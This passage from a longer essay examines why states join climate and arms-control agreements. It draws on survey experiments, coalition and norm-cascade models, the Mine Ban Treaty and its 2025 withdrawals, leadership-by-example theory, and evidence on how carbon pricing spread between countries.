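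| Expected effect of the tax | Own country alone | Other major economies too |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 53% | 59% |
| Avoids most of the damage | 57% | 62% |
| Avoids a little of the damage | 55% | 54% |

Among respondents who were not told about the tax's effect, foreign participation raised support by six percentage points. This modest gain could decide a close vote, since the researchers could not statistically distinguish 53 percent from an even split. Part of the gain may come from a belief that joint action works better. But participation still added five points among people who had already read that the tax would avoid most of the damage, so that belief can't explain all of it. Respondents also thought joint action would distribute the costs more fairly.

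A second experiment, which included Americans, asked people to choose between packages of policies at home and abroad. Raising the monthly household cost from the lowest level (€28 in France, $53 in the United States) to the highest (€113 and $213) reduced support by 17 points. Higher costs abroad also reduced support, by about a third as much. Bechtel and colleagues note that a free rider should prefer higher costs abroad. They suggest that respondents either expected pressure to match the foreign effort or did not want to burden people elsewhere. However, a university summary of the study, *Public more likely to support climate action if other countries commit as well* (2022), reports that a higher carbon price at home reduced support by only about five points when other industrialised countries also imposed high costs.

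Other surveys find less evidence that public support for climate action depends on what other countries do. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer gave about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States different information about other countries' behaviour. They concluded that broken commitments abroad were unlikely to erode public support for the agreement. Aklin and colleagues describe an experiment by Tvinnereim, Lachapelle and Borick in which reciprocity mattered to Scandinavians but hardly to North Americans.

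Aklin and colleagues ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in ten countries in October 2021. Respondents read that the world needed an average emission cut of 30 percent, then chose how much their country should promise to cut by 2030. Later they learned of a hypothetical foreign pledge 10 points lower than their own choice, equal to it or 10 points higher, and chose again. Some of these pledges made the last 10 points depend on other countries. Only an unconditional pledge above respondents' first choice raised their second choice, and only slightly.

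Lower foreign pledges led people to choose smaller cuts. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the public takes little interest in what other countries do. People may have been reciprocating, or they may have moved towards the last number they had seen.

In another experiment, respondents compared promises that their own country could make. They preferred small cuts to be unconditional, but when the total cut was large, making the last 10 points conditional on other countries raised support by around 5 percentage points. Voters seem willing to do what they regard as their country's share without waiting for others, but want other countries to join them in doing more. The samples came from online panels, and in India only from English speakers, so they may not represent whole populations.

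These experiments don't test the standard model directly, because a government could free ride even if its voters ignored other countries. They do suggest that an agreement can make ambitious policies somewhat easier to defend at home.

### How governments explain themselves

Governments' own explanations include both motives. In *Exploring the problem structure of policy making*, Aldal studied the five states that strengthened their Paris pledges in 2022: Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. She examined their speeches at the annual climate conferences and their domestic press releases from 2021 and 2022, using Aklin and Mildenberger's list of each theory's predictions.

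All five states referred to both collective action and domestic conflict. Collective action came up more often in international speeches than in domestic ones, and more often in 2022 than in 2021. The two democracies, Australia and Norway, referred to domestic conflict more than the others did. But ministers at a climate conference have good reason to talk about common effort whatever their motives, and autocracies may prefer not to mention their domestic conflicts. The study also leaves out states that did not raise their pledges, where the obstacle should be easiest to see.

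### What a treaty would have to do

If free riding is the main obstacle, a treaty should discourage states from staying out, through trade penalties or a rule that it takes effect only once enough states join. If the main obstacle is instead domestic opponents, the treaty should help supporters win, for example by financing clean industries, compensating workers who lose their jobs or keeping a policy in place long enough to create companies that depend on it. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, also disputes the usual view that climate institutions face a free-rider problem.

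The ten-state example gives a rough idea of what each approach could achieve. The table shows total restraint when business lobbies make every government count costs twice, and when they have no influence.

| | Each state acts alone | All ten cooperate fully |
|---|---|---|
| Governments count costs twice | 5 | 50 |
| Governments count costs once | 10 | 100 |

For a purely global good, overcoming free riding multiplies restraint by ten, while removing the lobbies only doubles it. Even if domestic supporters won completely, each country would still do what is best for itself. The gap narrows when most of the benefit stays in the country that exercises restraint. With a spillover ratio of 0.1, full cooperation would nearly double restraint, to 9.5 units with the lobbies and 19 without them, so the two obstacles would matter about equally.

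The table leaves out changes in cost, which are the best reason to build up domestic supporters. Suppose that each country can cut at most 10 units, which is all it emits, and that investment in clean energy lowers the cost of cutting emissions by 90 percent. Each country would then eliminate its emissions for its own benefit, leaving no further cuts on which others could free ride. If the cost fell by less, national and collective interests would still differ, and some penalty or condition would still be needed.

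Some measures both deter free riding and strengthen a treaty's supporters. A tariff on goods from countries without a carbon price, which the European Union had announced when Colgan and colleagues wrote, makes free riding more expensive. It also protects companies that pay the price at home and gives exporters in other countries a reason to ask their governments for a similar policy. But countries are unlikely to ratify strong penalties while the companies that would lose from them can still block the vote, so a treaty may have to strengthen its supporters before it can deter free riding.

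## Norms that spread between states

If governments dislike being among the few that refuse an agreement, membership might spread even if the treaty contains no penalty. The standard model leaves this dislike out of a state's payoff. Other states can express disapproval without a vote, whereas a trade penalty needs one that domestic opponents could block.

### What counts as a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as European states. People who share a norm think that one ought to follow it, and they disapprove of those who don't.

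This sense of "ought" separates norms from other causes of uniform behaviour. Governments may repeat a practice out of habit, and nobody objects when they stop. They may also behave alike out of interest or incapacity. States without nuclear weapons, for example, cannot test them. Laws, which are rules that a legislature has passed or that states have accepted in a treaty, often contain norms, but a norm can exist without a law. Women's suffrage, for instance, began to spread rapidly before any international rule required it.

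Beliefs about right conduct are hard to observe, so Finnemore and Sikkink look at how governments justify themselves. The United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, which they argue it would not have needed to do without a norm against mines. This test avoids inferring a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to cause, but they don't always apply it. They write that slavery would have been impossible without the belief that it was appropriate. Online reading notes titled *Finnemore and Sikkink*, on adambrown.info, call this a tautology, because slavery is then the evidence for the belief.

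### The life cycle of a norm

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm begins with "norm entrepreneurs", who try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. One example was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The committee promoted the first Geneva Convention, which required armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral.

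If entrepreneurs win over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which states adopt the norm quickly, many without pressure from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to governments' desire to appear legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. Approval abroad also helps a government at home, since citizens judge it partly by what other countries say about it. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

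Many norms never reach a tipping point. Some of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the norm against alcohol did not reach one. One explanation is that norms spread best when they would give people legal equality or protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause.

Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan's study of women's suffrage has the clearest numbers. By 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, 20 states had adopted it, about a third of those then existing. Another 48 followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that cascades rarely begin before about a third of all states have adopted a norm, although some states count for more than others. They concede that scholars have not explained why tipping happens or how to predict it.

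The standard model can accommodate norms that spread between states if those norms change its payoffs. States may be worse off if they stay out of the coalition, care about fairness and reciprocity, or come to want restraint for its own sake.

### A price for staying out

Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, add a cost to staying outside the agreement that grows with the number of members. They interpret this cost as a government's discomfort at breaking a social norm, though exclusion from trade agreements would have the same effect in their equations.

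Suppose that in the ten-state example, with b = c = 1, an outsider loses σ for each member of the coalition. A state that leaves a coalition of k then loses σ(k − 1), so its gain from staying becomes

(k − 1)(σ − (k − 3)/2)

A member of a coalition of k states does better by leaving once k exceeds 3 + 2σ, where σ is the strength of the penalty for staying outside. At σ = 0.1 the coalition stays at three, and a fourth state joins only when σ reaches 0.5. To hold all ten together, σ would have to be 3.5, and a lone outsider would then lose 31.5 units, more than three times its payoff without an agreement. The penalty has little effect because each new member makes all the others do more, so the saving from leaving soon outgrows the penalty.

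The result is different if the treaty requires every member to contribute a fixed 2 units of restraint. A state that joins gains 1 unit of extra benefit and gives up 1.5, so it loses 0.5 on balance, however many others have joined. With σ = 0.1, no state wants to join first, but once five have joined, a sixth follows and increases the pressure on the seventh. "Nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are therefore both stable. If everybody joins, total restraint is 20 and each state gets 18, more than either members or outsiders get from the three-state agreement.

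More generally, a treaty that requires q units leaves a joining state worse off by (q − 1)²/2. The table shows how this loss moves the tipping point with a hundred states and σ still at 0.1.

| Fixed restraint per member | Net cost of joining | Members needed before another state joins | Total restraint if all join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 200 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 300 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 45 | 400 |
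| 5 | 8 | 80 | 500 |
| 6 | 12.5 | More than exist | – |

Cascades therefore suit treaties with modest, fixed obligations better than treaties whose obligations deepen as more states join. Modest treaties can still be worth having, because the deep agreement among three of a hundred states yields only 106 of the 10,000 units of restraint that full cooperation would yield. The tipping point need not be a third of all states, as it is in the table, because it depends on how burdensome the treaty is and how much governments mind disapproval.

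The illustration assumes that each new member adds the same amount to the penalty. Hoel and Schneider allow other patterns and show that, if the penalty rises steeply enough, a small coalition and full membership can both be stable even when the treaty deepens. They offer no evidence on how steeply disapproval rises in practice.

Hoel and Schneider mainly examine whether members should pay outsiders to cut emissions. Such payments tend to shrink the coalition, because a state can be paid to cut emissions without joining, and total emissions may end up higher. An official system of payments might also make staying out more acceptable, which would also weaken the norm, but Hoel and Schneider leave this effect out of their comparison.

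### Fairness and reciprocity

A government may also compare its own position with that of others. Lange and Vogt (2003), in *Cooperation in International Environmental Negotiations due to a Preference for Equity*, find that states with a preference for equity form larger coalitions, and that even full cooperation can be stable. But if states choose their emission levels without first deciding whether to join a coalition, equity preferences don't improve the outcome.

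Glaus and Winkler (2026), in *International Environmental Agreements under Other-regarding Preferences*, are less optimistic about membership. In their model, states dislike being either worse off or better off than others, to different degrees. The coalition is usually only slightly larger than in the standard model. Members restrain themselves less and outsiders more, presumably because outsiders are normally better off than members. In their numerical illustration, total restraint increases substantially, mainly because of the outsiders.

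Reciprocity means returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm, even when doing so brings no gain. Nyborg (2018), in *Reciprocal climate negotiators*, finds that an agreement with no members is always stable, and that one that includes every state is stable if reciprocity is strong enough. A small coalition can also be stable. The working-paper version, *Reciprocal Climate Negotiators* (2014), sets out the model, in which each state either restrains itself or does not.

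Suppose that when one of twenty states restrains itself, it loses 2.5 and every state, itself included, gains 1. Without reciprocity, the stable coalition has three members. Now suppose that helping the others is worth 3 to a state when all of them restrain themselves and −3 when none do, and that this value changes linearly in between. Restraint leaves a state 1.5 worse off on balance, and the value of helping reaches 1.5 when three-quarters of the others restrain themselves. A state therefore restrains itself if at least 15 of the other 19 do. Nyborg's equations then give stable coalitions of zero, five and twenty states.

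The coalition of five survives because it would collapse if any member left. Its members resent the fifteen outsiders, and the agreement achieves little more than the usual three-state one. The coalition of twenty survives only if nearly every state cares about reciprocity. If only fifteen did, each would see at most fourteen others restrain themselves, and the coalition would fail.

In Nyborg's model, the tipping point is always more than half of the other states, however strong reciprocity is. This kind of reciprocity cannot explain a cascade that begins at a third of the other states, unless something else brings in the states between a third and a half.

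Nyborg cites experiments in which the share of participants who contributed more when others did ranged from 42 percent in Japan to 81 percent in the United States. The respondents of Aklin and colleagues behaved somewhat similarly, choosing smaller cuts after reading about lower foreign pledges. These results concern individuals, and Nyborg does not claim that governments have reciprocal preferences. She suggests, however, that an elected government might act reciprocally if it believed that the median voter was reciprocal.

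### Coming to want restraint

Norm entrepreneurs usually hope to change what a government wants. In the standard model this would mean a higher b, which leads members of the agreement to restrain themselves more but doesn't lead more states to join. If b doubles in all ten states, total restraint doubles from 16 to 32.

Diamantoudi, Hnatyshyn and Sartzetakis (2025), in *Shaping Climate Cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion with a more explicit norm. In their model, states feel pride when they emit less than the world average and shame when they emit more. If all states choose their emissions at the same time, everyone emits less but the coalition does not grow, and it shrinks if members feel the norm more strongly than outsiders. This is probably because a state can also earn pride by limiting its emissions outside the agreement. The coalition grows if it sets its emissions first and outsiders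 respond, provided members and outsiders feel the norm equally strongly.

Altruism has mixed effects on coalition size. Diamantoudi and colleagues report a model by Van der Pol and others in which modest concern for other countries can keep every state in the agreement. When Schopf applied that concern to states' choice of emissions as well as their decision to join, the coalition never exceeded six members. Eichner and Pethig found that a sense of duty to join enlarges coalitions, while a sense of duty to cut emissions tends to shrink them.

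A norm's life cycle may involve both a change in what states want and a penalty for staying out. In the ten-state illustration, a fixed treaty needs five members before other states have a reason to join. Persuasion could bring in those five, and social pressure could then bring in the rest, even if they still see no merit in the treaty.

### The landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 looks like a good case for this account. It prohibits parties from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines, and these prohibitions stay the same however many states join. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, about 60 states, roughly a third of all states, supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 signed the treaty in December.

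Price's 1998 study of the campaign against landmines, as Finnemore and Sikkink report it, emphasises the activists' use of graphic images of injuries and gives some governments a larger part than others. France and Britain produced mines, so their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 mattered. A state that neither made nor used mines added to the number of supporters but gave up little. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela was very influential, especially in Africa.

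The treaty banning anti-personnel mines had 166 parties by December 2025, but major military powers, whose restraint would have mattered most, had not joined. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, a French news report, lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the 35 states outside the treaty.

The norm against landmines may still have influenced some states that never joined the treaty. The United States never joined but limited its own use of mines until the Trump administration reversed those limits in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. Casualties have also fallen. Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*, a Romanian news report, gives about 25,000 a year in 1999, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives at least 6,929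 for 2025. The 2025 figure includes people hurt by other explosive remnants of war and was the highest since 2020. The treaty, mine clearance and the end of particular wars may all have contributed to the overall fall.

### What the withdrawals show

In 2025, five states became the first to withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals took effect six months after notice, between December 2025 and February 2026. All five governments cited security, mainly the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war, a step Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. Ukraine has since produced and used mines.

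Some of the states that left plan to acquire or produce mines, not just keep the option open. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and that Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

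Before the withdrawals, the norm could have seemed internalised in these countries, because they had kept to the treaty for years. But they had also faced less danger of invasion, so their compliance did not show how much they would give up for the norm. Downs and colleagues raised the same difficulty about treaties that require little of states. If an internalised norm is one that people no longer question, this one either had never been internalised or stopped being so when the threat grew. The matter should not be settled by definition, because if a norm counts as internalised only while states obey it, no withdrawal could be evidence against internalisation.

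The norm against mines still exists by Finnemore and Sikkink's test. The Finnish army says it would place mines responsibly, map them and plan their removal, assurances it would not need to give if nobody objected to mines. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian parliamentary official, argued that his country could not remain bound by rules when its enemy had no restrictions. Both statements recognise a standard without treating it as overriding military need.

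The response to the withdrawals was also mild. At least 22 parties, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern, but Human Rights Watch mentions no sanctions. To a government that fears invasion, such concern matters little compared with having a weapon it thinks it needs.

In the fixed treaty among ten states, such departures could spread once five states leave. When all ten are members, a state that leaves loses 0.9 and saves only 0.5, so it has reason to stay. Suppose a threat raises the saving to 1.2 for some states, and they leave. If four leave, the other six still have just enough reason to stay, but if five leave, each remaining state has only four fellow members. It would then lose 0.4 by leaving and save 0.5, so the remaining states leave too.

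The landmine ban seems far from that point. Five of its 166 parties left, and it had 162 in November 2026. Simone Wisotzki, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, nevertheless called the withdrawals a dangerous precedent that other parties might follow if a conflict put them under similar pressure.

Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Lebanon, by contrast, joined on 1 May 2026 during an armed conflict, after years of citing its security situation as an obstacle. A threat therefore does not always keep a state from accepting the norm. But Lebanon says it has never produced or exported antipersonnel mines, and it has many to clear from its own land, so it probably gave up less by joining than Poland or Finland would have by staying.

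### Influence or similar conditions

The main objection to treating a rapid series of ratifications as a cascade is that states in similar conditions may act alike without influencing one another, just as people on the same street open their umbrellas when it rains. The speed of the landmine campaign does not rule this out, because the December 1997 signing gave every government the same deadline. Many of them might have signed that month even if none had cared what the others did.

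The suffrage study compares what predicted adoption before and after 1930 to try to separate the two explanations. Before 1930, Western countries with strong national women's movements were the most likely to adopt women's suffrage, and no country did so without strong domestic pressure. After 1930, countries adopted it even without such pressure, and international influences mattered far more. Similar domestic movements can't explain that change, but a shared event might, since many countries wrote new constitutions after the Second World War.

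Researchers can also compare states that are similar domestically but have different neighbours, trading partners or allies. If a state tends to ratify after its partners do, and its own wealth, institutions and exposure to the problem don't explain the timing, it is more likely that its partners influenced it. The comparison never fully isolates influence, because partners tend to be alike in ways that researchers fail to measure. Influence also need not come from a norm. Candidates for the European Union, for example, had to ratify the Kyoto Protocol to join.

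The mine ban withdrawals raise the same problem in reverse. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on the same day, which suggests coordination, but they also face the same threat. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, yet it has stayed in the treaty, so bordering Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals. Withdrawals by states whose security had not worsened would be better evidence that states influence each other to leave, but all five states that have left so far border Russia.

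## Leading by example

A state can also lead by example, exercising restraint before others do and without a promise from them, in the hope that they will follow. It does more than b/c, the amount that would be best for it if nobody responded.

An example can help start a norm, but followers may copy it simply because they see that it worked, without believing that they ought to. Leading by example also differs from a bargaining concession, which a state makes in return for something. The European Union's 2010 pledge contained both: an unconditional cut and a further cut that depended on others. Restraint that pays for itself is also different, because it needs no followers. According to the Porter hypothesis, environmental rules can prompt enough innovation to more than repay their cost. Schwerhoff (2013), in *Leadership and International Climate Cooperation*, contrasts this with leadership,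 where the leader recovers its costs only if others act too.

### When others do less

In the ten-state example, if one state leads by doubling its restraint from 1 to 2 units, the other nine don't change theirs. Total restraint rises from 10 to 11. The leader gains 1 from the extra restraint but gives up 1.5 to provide it, so it ends up half a unit worse off.

The others restrain themselves less if restraint becomes less valuable the more of it there already is. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues model this for one leader and one follower in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*. If each unit of restraint lowers the value of the next by d, the follower reduces its own restraint by d/(c + d) units for every unit the leader adds. With c = 1 and d = 0.05, that is the response of about 0.05 units mentioned earlier. Nine followers would each reduce their restraint by only about 0.03 units,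 because each also responds to the others' reductions. That may be too small to notice in any one country, but together the nine would undo almost a third of the leader's effort.

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, gave the classic warning against unilateral emissions cuts. In his analysis, total emissions at best fall by less than the leader's cut. If the countries negotiate afterwards, they can end up emitting more than if the leader had not cut first.

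An early move can spoil a negotiation. Suppose two countries can each adopt a policy that costs it 5 and brings both countries a benefit of 3. Neither would adopt it alone, since it would lose 2, but each gains 1 if they agree to adopt it together. If one country adopts the policy before the talks and cannot credibly threaten to repeal it, it has nothing left to offer in return for the other's adoption. The other already enjoys the benefit of 3 and would lose 2 by adopting the policy too, so the talks fail and only one country adopts it.

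Emissions can also rise abroad through leakage, even if no industry moves and no government changes its policy. When a leader burns less fuel, the world price falls and others burn more. If fuel demand and supply respond equally to price, the model in Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues' survey implies that higher emissions elsewhere offset 47 percent of the cut made by a leader with a tenth of world emissions. For a leader with half of world emissions, the offset is 33 percent, because less of the world is left to buy the cheaper fuel. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, add an income effect, since changes in trade affect other countries' incomes and so how much they will pay to cut emissions.

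### Proof by sacrifice

So far we have assumed that everyone knows how much restraint is worth. If the leader knows more than the others, its example can change what they believe. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, studied this kind of leadership inside organisations, where people follow a leader voluntarily and the leader may have reasons to mislead them. One way for the leader to convince them is to make a sacrifice that would not be worthwhile if the leader's claim were false.

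Suppose that b is the same for every country, either 1 or 3, and that only the leader knows which. A country that restrains itself by q units loses q²/2. Each of five followers sees what the leader does, infers b and chooses q equal to b, which is the best choice for a country acting alone. The followers have no reason to trust an announcement that b is 3, because the leader would like them to believe this even when b is 1.

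| Situation | Leader's restraint | Each follower's restraint | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| b is 1 and the leader is truthful | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| b is 1 and the leader passes it off as 3 | 3 | 3 | 13.5 |
| b is 3 and nobody believes it | 3 | 1 | 19.5 |
| b is 3 and the leader proves it | 5.5 | 3 | 46 |

When b is 1, imitating a leader that knows b to be 3 raises the payoff from 5.5 to 13.5. Three units of restraint therefore prove nothing. To be believed, the leader has to do so much that imitation no longer pays, which means that

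q + 15 − q²/2 ≤ 5.5

The left side is the payoff to a leader that exercises q units and deceives the followers when b is really 1. The condition holds when q is about 5.5 or more. When b is 3, a leader that exercises about 5.5 units gets about 46, compared with 19.5 if the followers think b is 1. It would have got 49.5 if the followers had known b from the start, so having to prove b lowers its payoff by about 3.

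The required sacrifice grows with the number of followers, because the leader gains more by deceiving more of them. Three units are just enough with one follower, but the leader must sacrifice almost 10 with twenty.

Information of this kind leaves the followers' average restraint unchanged. Without a leader, if they thought both values of b equally likely, each would exercise 2 units. After seeing what the leader does, each exercises 3 units when b is 3 and 1 unit when b is 1. The followers do more when restraint is worth more, but a well-informed country that does little gives the others a reason to do less.

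The signal also does not stop free riding. Even when the followers know that b is 3, each does only what is best for itself, and total restraint is about 20 units, compared with 108 under full cooperation among the six countries.

How well this describes climate policy depends on what leaders know that others don't. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues point out that much of the relevant information is public, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A government may know more about how politically difficult its own policies are, but it is less clear why that knowledge should apply to other countries.

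Laboratory experiments support the basic mechanism. In an experiment by Potters and co-authors, described by Schwerhoff, only some participants knew the value of a common project. When an informed participant contributed first, the others copied the contribution. A later experiment attributed most of the effect of leadership to the information that the leader's contribution conveyed. Glöckner and co-authors found that followers responded less to contributions that had cost the leader little. In *Leadership and Economic Theory*, Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) object that Hermalin's account leaves out inspiration, which may be what many people mean by leadership.

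### Three channels and a reply

Schwerhoff (2016), in *The economics of leadership in climate change mitigation*, grouped the reasons to expect followers into three channels. Followers may respond out of fairness, reciprocity or respect for a norm. They may learn from the leader's sacrifice, as in Hermalin's model. Or the leader may make restraint cheaper or less risky for them by developing technology, trying out policies and showing what those policies cost. He concluded that simple free riding was unlikely to dominate the response.

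The evidence for the first channel comes largely from experiments with individuals. Moxnes and Van der Heijden presented their experiment as a climate problem and found that groups with a leader invested 13 percent more on average than groups without one. The leaders did not fully recover what leading had cost them. Rivas and Sutter found that groups contributed much more when the leader had volunteered than when the experimenters had imposed one, and about a quarter of participants were willing to volunteer. States that lead on climate policy are volunteers too, but they differ greatly in wealth, and in another experiment differences in wealth weakened the effect of leadership.

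In the second channel, a sacrifice can signal either that restraint is valuable to everyone or only that the leader cares about it. In the standard model, learning only that the leader cares should not change what a self-interested follower does, because the follower's own b is the same as before. That signal helps only if followers are willing to cooperate with someone they trust to do the same.

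The third channel does not depend on goodwill. In the earlier example, the leader raises its restraint from 1 to 2 units and loses half a unit. If its effort lowers costs by 10 percent for each of the other nine states, each raises its restraint from 1 to 1.11 units. Together they add 1 unit, and the leader ends up half a unit better off. It would break even with a cost reduction of about 5 percent.

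Technology does spread in this way. Schwerhoff cites research finding that foreign technology played an important part in the rise of wind turbine manufacturing in India and China. Harrington and co-authors compared the forecast and actual costs of regulations and found that most forecasts were too high. A leader can correct that error for everyone else. Policies spread too. The European Union's emissions trading scheme borrowed heavily from an American scheme for sulphur dioxide and became a model for later schemes.

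Reingewertz (2017), in *Will leading by example help in mitigating climate change?*, replied that all three channels have shortcomings and that free riding and leakage may outweigh their effects. He wanted leaders to form climate clubs and impose sanctions on trading partners that stay out. Simulations by Bréchet and co-authors give his doubts some support. Major countries hardly changed their policies in response to European leadership unless emissions trading linked those policies to Europe's. By contrast, Bosetti and De Cian found that the spread of technology eventually outweighed free riding and leakage through fuel prices.

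Schwerhoff's later survey with Kornek and others is more cautious than his 2016 article. It lists nine ways in which others may respond, three that raise their emissions and six that lower them. The survey leaves open whether the net effect is positive or negative, because that depends on the size of the responses rather than their number, and nobody had measured the positive responses to global climate leadership well enough to add them up.

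### How carbon pricing spread

Some of the missing evidence comes from carbon pricing, which governments introduce through a tax or tradable emission permits. In *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies* (July 2023), Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff reported that when one country adopts a carbon price, others become more likely to do so. The method and detailed estimates below come from their 2022 working paper, *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation*, and the final article's numbers may differ somewhat.

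The working paper covers 179 countries between 1988 and 2021, of which 60 introduced a carbon price. It estimates a country's chance of adopting one in a given year from its income, growth, emissions and economic structure, and from which other countries already have one. Linsenmeier and colleagues weighted the other countries in six ways, using distance, shared borders, trade and combinations of these. Under all six weightings, adoption elsewhere had a positive and statistically significant effect on a country's chance of adopting. The model fitted best when large economies nearby had the most influence.

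| Country that adopts first | Country that may follow | Increase in the yearly chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | United States | 16% |
| France | Germany | 17% |
| Japan | China | 10% |
| China | United States | 3% |

These are percentage increases in a chance that is usually small. If a country has a 1 percent chance of adopting a carbon price each year, an increase of 16 percent raises it to 1.16 percent. The chance that the country adopts one within thirty years then rises from 26 percent to between 29 and 30 percent.

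Even an effect this small can reduce emissions more than the leader's own cuts do. If a country emits a hundredth as much as its neighbour, it only has to raise the neighbour's chance of adoption by one percentage point for the expected cut abroad to match the cut at home. Linsenmeier and colleagues simulated adoption from 2020 to 2050, assuming that every carbon price reduces emissions by 1 percent a year. For 76 percent of the countries that had no carbon price in 2020, adopting one would cut emissions more abroad than at home. In the simulations that began in 1988, most large economies cut more at home because they emit so much.

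These foreign cuts cannot be added up because several leaders may each get credit for the same follower. When the simulation instead compares worlds with and without diffusion, diffusion brings in only an additional 11 percent of the world's countries and 9 percent of global emissions by 2050. If adoption becomes twice as likely for other reasons, the gain in countries from diffusion rises to 29 percentage points. Setting an example can therefore be the most useful thing a small country does about climate change, even if much of the problem remains.

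### What the study can rule out

The model allows for worldwide trends, so the growing popularity of carbon pricing after the Kyoto Protocol cannot explain the result on its own. The estimate also changes little when each continent has its own trend, so an event affecting a whole continent is an unlikely explanation. Linsenmeier and colleagues gave all EU members the same adoption year, so that countries joining the EU at different times would not look like leaders and followers.

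They also ran a placebo test, replacing the real distances between countries with random ones. The effect was no longer significant, which they found reassuring, but the test was not very precise. The placebo estimate was 4.4 with a standard error of 8, so the test could not rule out a false effect as large as the real estimate of 6.7.

The design cannot exclude causes that neighbours share with each other but not with the rest of their continent. It also can't separate the force of example from other influences, such as the World Bank's promotion of carbon pricing or competition between industries, which can also lead governments to follow one another. When the working paper analyses carbon taxes and permit schemes separately, neither effect is significant. Linsenmeier and colleagues argue that governments usually decide to price carbon before choosing a method. They also suspect that imitation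 mattered more than learning, because neighbours often followed too quickly to have learned much.

In a policy brief, *Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow* (2023), they go further and write that countries can introduce carbon pricing without worrying about free riding. The study gives some evidence for this, since the estimated effect should have been negative if a neighbour's carbon price had mainly encouraged countries to wait. But the study records only whether a country has a carbon price, not how high it is, and a free rider can adopt a low one. A test based on strictness would be more informative. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) derive one from the standard theory in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*. If countries free ride, those with larger populations should have stricter policies, other things being equal, because more of the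 benefit stays at home.

### When an example draws followers

A leader that thinks ahead will count on the response. If every unit of its restraint leads the others to add R units in total, its best choice is

q = b(1 + R)/c

With b = c = 1 and R = 0.5, the leader exercises 1.5 units. If the others take back 0.3 units for each unit of the leader's, it exercises 0.7, less than it would if everyone moved at once. Going first can therefore be a way of leaving the work to others. In the ten-state example, reaching the 10 units of full cooperation would require R = 9, with each of the other states matching the leader unit for unit.

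Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues expect a stronger response to leaders that are able, credible and similar to large emitters. An able leader is good at developing technology and designing policy. A credible leader has the standing to establish a norm and can commit itself to what it has started. Similarity matters because large emitters learn most from a country whose economy resembles their own. Size has mixed effects, since a large country loses less of its emissions cut through leakage, while a small one can test a strict policy at little total cost.

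But they overestimate how strongly others imitate a leader. In their model of imitation, the follower's response ranges from 0.5 to 1 unit for each unit of the leader's restraint. The response is 0.5 even when the follower ignores the leader completely, because it includes restraint the follower would have exercised anyway. The change in the follower's restraint for each extra unit of the leader's ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the probability that the follower adopts the norm.

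An example is most likely to draw followers when it removes an obstacle, such as high costs, doubts about whether a policy works or the fear of being the only one to cooperate. It is more likely to invite free riding when the others already know all they need and the leader's restraint makes their own less valuable. Leading is riskiest just before a negotiation, when a government may give away concessions it could have traded. It can reduce that risk by doing enough to show that a policy works and offering to do the rest if others join, much as the European Union did in 2010.

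## Public fear and earlier weapons agreements

Governments may also seek an agreement because their own citizens are afraid, regardless of what other states have done. Large numbers of Americans and Europeans protested against nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed several nuclear arms treaties, but it is hard to show that the protests led to the treaties.

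### Two kinds of fear

People who fear a technology worry about what it does, whoever has it. Fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion in the open air, endangered American children whether the bomb was American or Soviet, so fear of fallout is a reason for a country to stop its own tests. People who fear a rival worry about what the rival will do with the technology, and that can be a reason to test more.

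People can know the facts about a weapon and still differ in what they fear most. Knopf (2018) points out in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that people who learn how destructive nuclear weapons are can draw different conclusions. Some want to abolish them, some want to make sure neither side gains by striking first, and others want to have more than the enemy.

In the standard model, fear of a technology raises b, as does a norm that makes governments value restraint more. Doubling b in the ten-state example doubles total restraint from 16 to 32, but the coalition still has three members.

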